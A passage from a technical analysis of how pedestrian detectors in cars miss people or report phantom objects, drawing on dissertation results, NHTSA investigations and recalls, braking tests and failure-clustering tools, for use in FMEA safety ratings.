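They also looked for a confidence threshold at which a detector misses nobody in the foreground. When they accepted boxes with scores as low as 0.01, 37 of the 44 detectors found all 348 people, and the other seven missed one each. Avoiding misses this way produced many phantoms. Even the detector with the fewest produced 0.48 per image at its best threshold, or about five per second at ten frames per second. Finding all 348 people is also still compatible with a true miss rate of almost 1%.

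### Hidden pedestrians

Feifel and colleagues sort hidden pedestrians into three groups but do not report miss rates for them. The older CityPersons subsets give some indication. In the dissertation, Feifel tested a detector with the HRNet backbone and obtained these scores:

| Visible share of the pedestrian | Miss rate score |
|---|---|
| At least 90% | 6.2% |
| 65% to 90% | 7.4% |
| Less than 65% | 41.6% |

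The detector performed well on people who were up to about a third hidden, and much worse beyond that. Occlusion is a plausible cause, because covering most of a person removes the features that the network relies on, but it may not explain the whole increase in misses. Feifel notes that people who label images find it hard to draw a full box around someone behind a car or in a large group. If the labeller and the detector estimate the hidden part differently, their boxes may not overlap enough, and the evaluation records a miss even though the detector found the person.

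A network designed for crowded scenes may reduce these misses. F2DNet, which has extra components for refining and suppressing detections, has a miss rate of 32.6% on the heavily hidden group in Feifel's comparison. That is about a fifth lower than the rate for Feifel's detector, although both use HRNet and score almost the same on the "reasonable" subset (8.7% and 8.8%). Different teams trained the two detectors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra components. F2DNet still misses about a third of the heavily hidden people, which is a reason to also make the car slow down beside parked vans and crowds.

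### Where the detector loses an object

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) looked for the stage at which a detector loses an object, rather than at properties of the pedestrian such as distance and occlusion. They studied Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, and RetinaNet, which classifies a dense grid of boxes directly. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN classifies 1,000 regions and RetinaNet classifies 163,206 boxes.

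Both detectors then adjust the position of each box, give it a score for every class, and delete duplicates. If two boxes with the same label overlap heavily, only the one with the higher score remains.

For every missed object, Miller and colleagues' program works back through these stages. It looks for adjusted boxes that overlap the object with an IoU of at least 0.5. If one of these boxes has the right label and a score of at least 0.3, the detector found the object but then deleted the box as a duplicate. If these boxes reach that score only for other classes, the classifier mistook the object for another class. If they don't reach it for any class, the classifier treated the object as background. If no adjusted box overlaps the object enough, the program checks whether any of the original regions did.

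The table shows the results on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object.

| How the detector lost the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No region fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The adjustment moved a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier took the object for background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier took it for another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
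| The detector deleted the correct box as a duplicate | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The classifier caused most misses. These include the cases where a good box was deleted, because the classifier's scores determine which duplicate survives. Suppose one box fits a pedestrian well, with an IoU of 0.8 and a score of 0.6, while another has an IoU of only 0.45 but a score of 0.7. The detector keeps the worse box, and the evaluation counts the pedestrian as missed. The car still has a box in roughly the right place and would probably brake. The consequences are worse if the surviving box belongs to another person, which can happen when two people stand close together.

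This also shows why a team should not infer the cause of a miss from the detector's output alone. Miller and colleagues compared their results with TIDE, a tool that sorts errors by what the detector outputs. The classifier caused most of the misses that TIDE classes as localisation errors, though many of them look like faults in the part that positions the boxes. Improving the box adjustment would have fixed a part that caused at most 2.5% of the misses.

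Miller and colleagues suggest that detectors mistake objects for background because training regions without an object vastly outnumber those with one. The corresponding design-time measure is to give regions with objects more weight, but they did not test how much this would reduce misses. They did test larger backbones, and the largest lowered Faster R-CNN's miss rate on COCO to 27.6%, from a baseline they report as 30.0% in one place and 28.8% in another. The share of misses due to background errors hardly changed.

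The share of misses caused by each kind of error depends heavily on the images. On photographs from robots in underground tunnels, background errors caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. Eliminating every other kind of error would have prevented at most about 17% of the misses there, compared with between 22% and about 41% on COCO. None of the study's four image collections consists of road scenes, and the figures cover all kinds of objects, not only people. A carmaker would have to repeat the analysis on its own images and adapt the method for newer designs, including the detectors that Feifel and colleagues trained, which predict each pedestrian's centre and height directly and have no proposed regions to check.

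### Darkness and the direction a pedestrian faces

Miller and colleagues used ExDark, a collection of 7,363 photographs taken in low light. Faster R-CNN missed 28.4% of the objects in it, almost the same as on COCO. This does not show that darkness is harmless, because ExDark has only 12 classes of object and its pictures come from websites, where people tend to post photographs with a recognisable subject. Confusions between classes also made up a larger share of misses on ExDark, at 23% compared with 12% on COCO.

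Track tests give better evidence because the same car can approach the same kind of target in different light. *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, which Hsu presented at the 2023 Enhanced Safety of Vehicles (ESV) conference, reports tests of 11 vehicles. On a track without street lighting, each vehicle drove at 40 km/h towards a test pedestrian by day, at night with low beam, and at night with high beam. The pedestrian crossed from the near side or the far side, stood facing away, or walked away in front of the car. Hsu counted the pedestrian as detected when the car gave a forward collision warning.

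Night results with high beam were similar to those in daylight, but the other night results differed significantly. The headlight setting was the main change between the two night conditions, so poor illumination is a credible cause of the difference. But the warning is the output of the whole system, so a missing or late one could come from the camera, the network, or software that had detected the pedestrian but had not yet classified a collision as likely.

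Some vehicles also took longer to react to a pedestrian who was not crossing. A person seen from behind has a different outline from one seen from the side, and Hsu suggests checking whether the training images include both views. Miller and colleagues found a related effect when a person turned household objects in front of a robot. Confusion with another class became the most common reason for a miss, and its share of misses was 44 to 55 percentage points higher than on COCO. They infer that the training images lacked such views. Neither study added such views to the training data and measured whether detection improved, so the link remains a hypothesis. The warning software may also treat crossing and non-crossing pedestrians differently.

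Hsu found no pattern that held for all 11 vehicles, so a team can't copy an occurrence rating for darkness from one vehicle to another.

The design-time measure for darkness is to add night images and test each headlight setting separately. But of the eight pedestrian datasets Hsu reviewed, published between 2010 and 2020, only three included night scenes, and none of those recorded whether the car was using low or high beam. Three of the eight included rain, none included snow, and Hsu found no images with fog or smoke. These gaps make misses in such conditions more likely, but they cannot be used to explain the results of the 11 vehicles, because manufacturers do not publish their training data.

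### Children and other groups of pedestrians

A child's height affects both whether a detector finds the child and how an evaluation counts a miss. Feifel and colleagues count a person as foreground if they are at least 190 pixels tall in the image. A person 1.7 metres tall reaches that height at 22 metres, but a child 1.2 metres tall reaches it only at about 15.5 metres. Between those distances, a missed child counts as a background error, although the car could no longer stop in time from 30 km/h. In the dissertation, Feifel replaced the pixel height with the measured distance, which removes this problem.

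The dissertation sets the foreground limit at 24 metres and the background limit at 48 metres, the stopping distance from 50 km/h. Its stated parameters give 22 and 45 metres, so the published limits are slightly conservative.

Differences in size also complicate comparisons between age groups. Suppose a detector misses 4% of people taller than 190 pixels in the image and 10% of smaller ones, whatever their age. If half of the adults but only a fifth of the children are above that height, it misses 7% of the adults and 8.8% of the children. The children are at greater risk, so the FMEA should record the difference. But the cause is their size in the image, so adding more pictures of children at the same resolution might not help much. To find out whether the network also has a weakness specific to children, the team has to compare children and adults of equal height in pixels.

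Similarly, if the people with darker skin in a test set appear more often in night scenes, a higher miss rate for them could come from the lighting, the network's training or both. A fair test compares people with different skin tones at similar distances, in similar light and clothing. Feifel's categories are based only on distance and occlusion, so a good foreground score could hide a high miss rate for a small group.

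### Measured effects of changes in training

Feifel's dissertation tests several changes to a detector's training and design. The table shows the results for the MDLA backbone on real street images. They are miss rates in percent for clearly visible people, averaged over the nine thresholds and counting all false positives.

| Change | Foreground, before and after | Background, before and after |
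|---|---|---|
| Choose the checkpoint by the new scores instead of the "reasonable" subset | 3.75 → 2.18 | 4.10 → 5.07 |
| Train the network to label body parts as well | 2.18 → 3.03 | 5.07 → 5.70 |
| Compare image regions with learned prototypes | 2.18 → 0.92 | 5.07 → 6.89 |
| Adapt a network trained on synthetic images to real ones | 17.44 → 8.26 | 25.70 → 14.78 |

Choosing the checkpoint by a different score takes almost no extra work. For this comparison, Feifel trained the networks again and evaluated them with the new scores during training. Foreground scores improved for three of the four backbones, while background scores worsened for all four. Some of the improvement is expected, because Feifel chose and scored the networks on the same images and by the same measures. The result still shows that a team can miss fewer nearby pedestrians by accepting more misses of distant ones, without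 changing the network's design.

Labelling the head, torso, arms and legs was meant to make the detector's decisions more plausible. When every false positive counted, it raised the foreground score, where lower is better, for all four backbones. When only ghosts counted, the score fell for three of the four, including a drop from 1.16% to 0.24% for MDLA. Feifel attributes this to fewer ghosts but more badly placed boxes. The labelling's value as a remedy in the FMEA therefore depends on how well the car tolerates inaccurate boxes.

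The prototypes are four typical patterns that the network learns during training and then matches against the image. They reduced the foreground score by more than half and increased the background score by about a third. But Feifel reports no confidence intervals. In the 2022 experiments, the foreground scores of the 11 MDLA networks had a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, judging by their confidence interval. If the spread was similar here, chance alone could produce a difference of 1.26 points between two networks.

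Some of the lowest scores in the dissertation need caution. Feifel reports a foreground score of 0.08% for HRNet when only ghosts count. The group contains 416 people, so a single miss gives a miss rate of 0.24%. A geometric mean can't be lower than its smallest value, so the detector must have missed nobody at some thresholds. A zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the program must have replaced the zeros with a small number, which affects the score. If eight of the nine miss rates are 1% and the ninth is zero, replacing the zero with 10⁻⁶ gives a score of 0.36%, while 10⁻¹⁰ gives 0.13%. Differences between such scores are therefore weak evidence of which detector is safer. The number of missed people at a fixed threshold would be easier to interpret.

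The experiment with synthetic images gives the clearest evidence about a cause. Feifel trained the body-part detector once on computer-generated street scenes and once on real ones, then tested both versions on the same real images. The foreground score was 19.79% after synthetic training and 3.03% after real training, so the difference comes from the training data. Going from synthetic to real images is an extreme distributional shift, and a change from summer to winter would probably have a smaller effect.

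Feifel used unlabelled real images to reduce the gap between the detector trained on synthetic scenes and the one trained on labelled real images. A network trained on synthetic scenes, which groups the features of each body part, first detects pedestrians in the real images. Boxes with a score above 0.6 become training labels, and the training ignores areas with scores between 0.1 and 0.6 because they are too uncertain. A copy of the network is then trained on these labels and the synthetic images. This lowered the foreground score from 17.44% to 8.26%, closing almost two thirds of the gap.

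The automatic labels leave out pedestrians whom the first network missed, as with the older network that labels a fleet's video. A pedestrian with a score below 0.1 is neither labeled nor included in an ignored area, so the new network apparently learns to treat that person as background.

The usual design-time measure against image noise is to train on altered images. Feifel's robustness test changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of synthetic images and measured how clearly the network's internal features separated body parts from the background, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Only the hue changes had a marked effect, and the largest drop was 0.11. Without a count of missed pedestrians before and after the changes, this result doesn't show that the network would still detect a person in a noisy image.

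## Why vehicles brake for objects that are not there

Drivers notice phantom objects more easily than missed ones, because a phantom makes the car slow down on an empty road. When a detector misses a pedestrian, the driver often brakes anyway and never learns of the error. Some drivers complain to the authorities about phantom braking, but their complaints describe only the braking, so engineers have to trace it back to the part that caused it before they can fill in the FMEA row for phantoms.

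### Phantom braking in Tesla cars

In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. The opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), covers an estimated 416,000 cars and 354 complaints from the previous nine months. Drivers reported sudden braking at highway speeds, often several times in one drive. None of the complaints involved a crash.

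NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without any action by the manufacturer. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars. It counts 1,182 complaints to NHTSA and 25,731 reports to Tesla, or 25,900 in total excluding duplicates. NHTSA identified no collisions. In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², less than half of what a car can reach in an emergency stop. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

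The braking came from adaptive cruise control, used alone or as part of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features. NHTSA distinguishes adaptive cruise control from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which runs even when those features are off.

The investigation did not establish a cause, but many drivers described sunny weather with shadows on the road, and some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. In an FMEA, shadows would be a possible triggering condition, and radar would be an operation-time measure that the new cars lacked.

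Neither clue proves that shadows caused the braking. People do much of their motorway driving in daylight, and complaints leave out the times a car passed a shadow without braking. Engineers could compare how often the cars braked per kilometre with and without shadows, or edit the shadows out of recorded images and run the detector again. They would also have to check whether the detector had reported a vehicle at all, because the planning software could have caused the same braking by misjudging a real car in the next lane.

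The number of complaints is also a poor basis for an occurrence rating. NHTSA had received 99 by the end of 2021 and 758 by 4 May 2022, when it asked Tesla for information (NHTSA, 2022). NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so publicity may explain part of the increase. The closing document also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers without explaining how they relate to the 25,900 reports. Depending on that relationship, the share of cars with a report could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 3.7%.

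Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that addressed unexpected deceleration. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before it closed the case. The decline is consistent with a successful repair, but some owners may have stopped complaining. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard as its reason for closing the case and states that the closure does not rule out a safety defect.

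### False activation of emergency braking

General Motors gave a clearer cause for unexpected braking in its 2023 Chevrolet Colorado and GMC Canyon trucks. The front camera module may falsely detect an obstacle and trigger AEB, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Emergency braking can activate unexpectedly* (2024), a copy of the regulator's summary. The recall covers 55,755 trucks, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026) shows that 51,920 had received the remedy by April 2026.

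In the same year, General Motors sent dealers a bulletin about unwanted emergency braking in the 2024 Cadillac XT4, *False Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Events* (2024). The bulletin states that the cause "may be a limitation of the camera system" and instructs dealers to reprogram the camera module, not replace it. Both the cause and the remedy are what an engineer would expect of an insufficiency.

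Hyundai's 2026 recall concerns braking that looks similar to a driver but has a different cause. It covers 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, the form that a manufacturer submits to the regulator, Hyundai describes the camera software as "conservatively tuned", so that it can brake earlier than the driver expects. Pickup Truck Talk's *2025-2026 Hyundai Santa Cruz, Tucson Recall* (2026) reproduces more of the explanation, which includes speed and the driver's inputs among the parameters. The object ahead may well be real, in which case the detector detected it correctly and the error lies in the later decision about whether a crash is imminent.

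Cruise recalled its robotaxi software in 2024 because the cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind (Vehicle Safety Recalls, *Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024). The object was real, and braking could make a collision with it more likely.

Honda told NHTSA that complaints about its emergency braking may have been partly due to some customers' inadequate understanding of the system and its limits. But many CR-V and Accord owners alleged that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. Honda gave a similar explanation for the Insight and Passport. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* counts 412 reports for those two models that may relate to the problem.

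| Vehicles | Function that braked | Cause given by the maker | Reports and crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | Adaptive cruise control | None in the closing document | 1,182 complaints to NHTSA; no collisions identified |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | AEB | Camera software tuned to brake early | 376 reports; 4 rear-end crashes |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | AEB | Some drivers may misunderstand the system | 1,294 complaints; 31 alleging a crash |

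The Hyundai counts come from Consumer Reports (2026), which also mentions four injuries. Honda owners alleged a crash in about 2.4% of complaints. At that rate, the Tesla complaints would have included about 28 crashes, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Emergency braking systems normally brake harder than cruise control, which would explain some of the difference. A team should therefore rate the severity of a phantom object separately for each function that can act on it.

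### Where a phantom comes from

The same needless braking can originate in different parts of the car, and a measure for one part may have no effect on another. The table lists four origins of phantom objects and possible measures against them.

| Origin | Part responsible | Design-time measure | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Neural network | Add images with the misleading pattern but no object | Compare with radar or lidar |
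| Unfamiliar input | Neural network | Add examples of the new objects or conditions | Flag unfamiliar images |
| Picture or reflection of a real object | Network, or the software that should check depth | Add pictures and reflections, labelled as such | Measure depth at the reported position |
| Radar return from a bridge or metal plate | Radar and its software | Improve height measurement | Look for an obstacle in the camera image |

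The watermarked horse pictures, mentioned earlier as an example of a spurious correlation, also show how to create a phantom. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, the classifier's output changed from car to horse. Nothing else in the picture had changed, so the watermark must have caused the error. The classifier was an older type, not a neural network, and it labelled whole pictures. Engineers could run an equivalent test on a car's detector by adding crossing stripes to images of empty road and counting the pedestrians it reports.

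In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020), Dhamija and colleagues tested object detectors on images containing objects from classes absent from the training labels. A detector should ignore such objects, but the tested detectors often gave them a familiar label with very high confidence.

Some false positives are real objects with the wrong label. If the detector labels a scarecrow in the lane as a pedestrian, the car should still avoid the scarecrow, but a shadow labelled as a pedestrian is no reason to brake. An evaluation that counts both as false positives overstates needless braking, so the team should record whether anything solid was in the way.

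Errors caused by pictures are harder to classify, because a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a van does show a pedestrian, and the camera records it correctly. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues projected and displayed images of this kind and found that two commercial driver-assistance systems, one of them in a Tesla Model X, treated them as real objects. A network that relies only on appearance cannot reliably avoid this error. Preventing it may require a component that measures depth, such as a lidar or a second camera.

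A pedestrian's reflection moves like a real pedestrian, so a check for plausible movement would accept it. A depth measurement could show that the supposed person is behind a shop window.

Radar phantoms can arise without a neural network. Car radars measure distance and speed well, but many measure height poorly, so the echo from a bridge can resemble the echo from a vehicle stopped beneath it. A steel plate on the road also reflects strongly. Adding training images for the camera won't help with these radar errors. One common remedy is to ignore radar echoes from stationary objects, but this can also discard the echo from a stopped car.

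### Phantoms in a simulated car

Engineers can also study the effect of a phantom without knowing its cause. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered the information that perception sends to the control software of a simulated car, distortions they call hallucinations. The experiment covers the causal chain from error to hazard and involves no neural detector.

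In the simulation, the car must cross a one-way street on which five other vehicles have the right of way. It starts 250 metres from the junction. Its software predicts the gaps in traffic, chooses the nearest one it can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts the throttle and brake to arrive in the middle of it. A run ends when the car crosses safely, collides, or stops permanently because it has no safe gap.

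Nascimento and colleagues ran 8,695 simulations without added distortions and 9,661 with one of six types of distortion. Each phantom was a vehicle based on one of three cars in the crossing traffic. They set the probability of a phantom at five levels from 1% to 50%. In "intermittent" runs, the software made a new random draw every cycle, or about every 14.5 milliseconds. In "permanent" runs, it made one draw at the start, and the phantom either stayed until the end or never appeared. These settings give 30 combinations, with about 50 runs each.

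The results compare the odds of a collision, meaning the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one. The percentages below are approximations based on the published odds ratios and standard errors.

| Distortion | Odds compared with the baseline | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 1.00 | 1.3% |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | 6.3% |
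| Blind region | 4.92 | 6.0% |

Phantoms roughly doubled the collision rate, and missed vehicles increased it about fivefold. A phantom can lead to a collision here by making a safe gap look occupied. The software then aims for another gap, and if the phantom disappears a moment later, it may change the plan again when the car has less room to adjust.

The figures are averages that include runs in which a phantom was rare or absent. The five probabilities for the permanent runs have a mean of 18%, so more than four fifths of these runs should have contained no distortion. A phantom that was certain to appear would probably have caused more collisions than the table shows.

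The study also reports that the distortions reduced the car's smallest distance to other traffic, but they can't fully explain the reduction. Across all six types, the average distance in permanent runs was 1.73 metres shorter than the baseline of 8.62 metres. If only 18% of those runs contained a distortion and the rest matched the baseline, the affected runs would have to be about 9.5 metres shorter on average, which is more than the baseline distance itself. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results don't show the same offset, since distortions with a probability of 1% or 5% did not significantly change the odds of a collision.

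Nascimento and colleagues analysed collisions and distances, but not how often the car braked needlessly. This could be calculated from their logs, which include the position of the brake pedal. Because the simulation has no vehicle behind the automated car, it can't show how often a phantom leads to a rear-end collision, the hazard that the recall reports describe.

### The effect column

Whether needless braking causes a rear-end collision depends largely on how hard and how long the car brakes, and on how closely someone follows. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 30 metres apart. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² for a phantom object, and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later.

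If the phantom lasts one second, the front car slows to 22 m/s. The gap shrinks by 12 metres before the rear car matches that speed, leaving 18 metres. If the front car keeps braking towards a standstill, the rear car hits it after about 3.3 seconds while travelling 12 m/s (43 km/h) faster. An FMEA row that gives only "phantom vehicle" as the error covers both cases, so, as with missed objects, it should also specify how long the error lasts.

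The example also suggests that the car could brake gently while only one sensor reports an obstacle, and brake fully once a second sensor confirms it. This would reduce the harm from a brief phantom, but the car would also brake less strongly for a real obstacle that only one sensor detects.

A human driver can limit the effect of phantom braking by pressing the accelerator, as Tesla owners did. A driverless car lacks that option and needs a separate row in the FMEA table. Frequent false alarms may also make the driver a less reliable safeguard. Someone who has overridden many of them may override a real warning or switch the function off. Phantom braking can then lead to an injury on a later drive, when the system would have detected the obstacle correctly.

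Each complaint about a false alarm also gives the manufacturer a reason to make the system less sensitive. Hyundai's dealer bulletin *Front View Camera Forward Collision Avoidance (FCA) Logic Improvement (Recall 302)* describes the recall remedy as a software update for the front camera. Such an update may also delay braking for real obstacles, so the team has to repeat its tests for missed and late braking before release. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had software that delayed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

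### Tests for false activation

US regulation will require some evidence that automatic emergency braking (AEB) doesn't react to harmless objects. In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires AEB on new cars and light trucks and includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked vehicles. The car approaches at 80 km/h, and the system fails if it adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

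The rule as issued gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association of carmakers, challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025.

The steel plate mainly tests for false radar returns, and the parked vehicles test whether the system correctly locates an object beside its path. Neither test includes shadows, pictures of people or unfamiliar objects, so a camera network could pass both and still report phantoms in ordinary traffic. The rule would also not cover the braking in the Tesla complaints, because it came from cruise control.

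A few passes on a track also provide little evidence about rare events. To show with 95% confidence that a system brakes falsely less than once per 100,000 km, a manufacturer needs about 300,000 km of representative driving without a false activation. The two tests can expose a design that reacts to common metal objects, but they don't provide enough data to assign an occurrence rating.

### Are phantoms easier to filter out?

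Phantoms may be easier to detect in post-processing, as Burton argues, because the software has a reported box to check. How much this helps depends on whether the phantom lasts and whether the other evidence used to check the box is independent.

A common filter accepts an object only if the detector reports it in several successive frames. Suppose a detector processes ten frames per second and reports a phantom in one frame per 1,000, or 36 times an hour. If these errors are independent, a filter that requires three successive frames lets a phantom through about once in 28,000 hours. But if 1% of the phantom frames come from shadows or posters that each produce a run of ten, these runs pass the filter about once in 28 hours. The filter therefore removes most brief phantoms but lets through those with a lasting cause, which are also the ones that can keep a car braking.

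The filter also delays the response to a real pedestrian. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

Checking detections against another sensor can remove a persistent phantom, such as one caused by a shadow, because a shadow has no depth and returns no radar echo. This works less well if both checks use the same camera image. A second network trained on similar data may mistake the same shadow for a vehicle, so agreement between the two networks would not show that the vehicle is real. Out-of-distribution detection may not help, because shadows on sunny roads are common.

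The recalls and complaints support a narrower version of Burton's claim. Manufacturers could change the behaviour with software, and reports about Teslas declined after the updates. But the checks in production cars had not stopped these phantoms and premature reactions, and the public documents do not report how many obstacles the cars missed before and after the changes. Without those numbers, a fall in complaints could mean that the software recognises phantoms better or only that it brakes less often.

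## Finding causes from observed errors

So far, the rows of the FMEA table have come mainly from errors that a team can imagine in advance. A team can also start from the images that the network got wrong in a test. If a detector missed 1,500 pedestrians, an engineer would need a long time to look at every picture and guess what went wrong, and could easily overlook a weakness that appears in only ten of them. Researchers have therefore written programs that group the failed images, so that an engineer can look at a few from each group and propose a cause.

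### Sorting the failures

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, introduced one such program, called HUDD. It works as follows:

1. For each failed image, the program traces the wrong answer back through the network and calculates how much each unit contributed to it. The result is a relevance map, or heatmap, for every layer.
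2. The program compares the maps of every pair of images and merges similar images into groups. It does this for each layer and keeps the layer with the most uniform groups.
3. An engineer looks at a few images from each group and names what they share.
4. Engineers collect or generate new images, and the program picks those whose maps are closest to the groups.
5. Engineers label only the selected images. The program duplicates images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, and then retrains the network on the old and new images together.

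Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, replaced the relevance maps with a general description of each picture. Their program, SAFE, passes every failed image through VGG16, a network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, which turns the image into 512 numbers. Principal component analysis compresses these to 256, and a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then looks for regions where many images lie close together. SAFE does not need access to the tested network's internals, which a carmaker may lack if it bought the network from a supplier. SAFE took at most 3.5 minutes to extract the features, while HUDD needed up to 65 minutes to generate its relevance maps.

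HUDD groups images by what influenced the network's answer, whereas SAFE groups them by features extracted by a different network. SAFE could therefore group two images of pedestrians in the rain together even if the detector missed one pedestrian because of an umbrella and the other because of glare. DBSCAN also treats an image with too few close neighbours as noise and leaves it out. If a detector missed a single child in a carnival costume, that image could be discarded, so someone should also check the discarded images.

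### What the groups had in common

Both teams tested the same six kinds of network, none of which detects pedestrians. Four were for systems that the sensor supplier IEE was developing to monitor people inside the car. They estimate gaze direction, head position, the location of facial features, and whether the eyes are open. Of the other two, one recognises traffic signs and one determines whether a person is wearing glasses.

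The gaze network failed on 5,371 test images, which HUDD sorted into 16 groups. An engineer who views five images per group sees 80 in total, or 1.5% of the failures. In some groups the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the border between two directions. In one group the eye looked at the centre, but the network had no class for that direction. More training images may help with the borderline cases, but engineers have to add the missing class.

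To check the groups objectively, Fahmy and colleagues used computer-generated images and listed in advance the simulator settings likely to cause errors. They counted a group as explained if, for one of these settings, its images varied at most half as much as the failed images overall and their average was close to a risky value. By this rule, they explained 13 of 15 groups for gaze direction (elsewhere they count 16), 8 of 14 for open eyes and 15 of 17 for head position. For SAFE, the median shares of groups explained over ten training runs were 86%, 100% and 90%.

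The rule is easy to pass by chance. The borders between gaze directions are 45° apart, and an average within 11.25° of a border counts as close. Half of all angles are that close, so a group of similar gazes centred on a random angle would pass half the time.

The number of groups also depends on the program. For the glasses network, HUDD found 14 groups and SAFE found 2. For traffic signs, HUDD found 20 and SAFE a median of 9. A group is therefore not the same as a cause, although both papers call their groups "root cause clusters". The images in a group often share a triggering condition, such as a hidden eye. The cause of the errors could be that the training data contained too few hidden eyes.

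Attaoui and colleagues also asked 19 doctoral students to choose from a list what the images in a group had in common. With five images, 89% chose correctly, and with fifteen, 74% did, though this difference could be due to chance. The result suggests that people can recognise a shared feature from a few images, but the experiment didn't test whether that feature caused the errors.

### The gain from retraining

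Fahmy and colleagues adopt a stricter definition, under which removing a root cause reduces or removes the defect. Retraining the network comes closer to testing this. Both teams compared their programs with two baselines that used the same number of newly labelled images, chosen at random. One baseline retrained the network on all of these images, and the other retrained it only on those the network got wrong. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

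| Network | Before retraining | Better baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95 | 95.80 | 96.23 | 96.74 |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03 | 92.33 | 94.41 | 96.29 |
| Head position | 44.07 | 66.73 | 68.13 | 69.58 |
| Facial features | 44.99 | 73.83 | 75.23 | 79.17 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65 | 92.73 | 93.03 | 93.47 |
| Glasses | 84.12 | 96.67 | 97.04 | 97.14 |

HUDD improved accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points, but beat the better baseline by only 0.30 to 2.08 points. SAFE beat the better baseline by up to 5.34 points. For the glasses network, Attaoui and colleagues report a baseline of 97.04%, which would leave HUDD with no advantage.

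The head-position network had been trained on only six computer-generated faces, and the new images added two more. Adding a random sample of the new images raised the network's accuracy by almost 23 points, so most of the improvement came from adding new images of any kind.

The small advantage over the baselines may be overstated. HUDD and SAFE choose new images that resemble the failed test images, and both teams then measured accuracy on the same test set. The random baselines did not use the failed test images. A fairer comparison would use fresh test images. A team testing a proposed cause should also report the error rate for each group separately.

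HUDD traces relevance back from an output, but a detector reports no box for a missed pedestrian. Engineers would have to choose another output to start from, such as the low pedestrian score at the place where the person stood. For SAFE, they could crop each image to the missed pedestrian, since SAFE might otherwise group the images by how the street looks rather than how the pedestrian looks.

According to *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), each group of failures represents a usage scenario, and engineers can judge its likelihood, its impact on safety and possible countermeasures. These judgments provide most of the information for an FMEA row. But engineers can't calculate a failure rate from the groups alone, because they contain only failures. For example, a detector that missed 30 people with umbrellas has a miss rate of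 75% if the test set contained 40 such people, but 1% if it contained 3,000.

### Large pedestrians on bicycles

A visual analysis of a pedestrian detector shows how easily an observation can be mistaken for a cause. The analyst plotted each person's size in the image against the overlap between the network's output and the correct area. People who appeared larger generally had better overlap, but some had poor overlap. When the analyst selected the points for these exceptions, the tool displayed the images, and some of the "pedestrians" were riding bicycles.

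This suggests the hypothesis that the network detects cyclists poorly. To test it, the team first has to count the cyclists that the network detected well. Suppose 200 of 4,000 large people have poor overlap, and 40 of the 200 are cyclists. If the test set contains 400 large cyclists, 10% of them have poor overlap, compared with 4.4% of the others. If it contains 800, 5% of each group has poor overlap, and cyclists appeared in the selection only because there were many of them in the test set.

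Even a real difference would not show that bicycles cause the errors, because cyclists also lean forward, move faster and often ride at the edge of the road. The labels may also be inconsistent about whether the bicycle counts as part of the person, which would lower the overlap between prediction and label even when the network found the rider.

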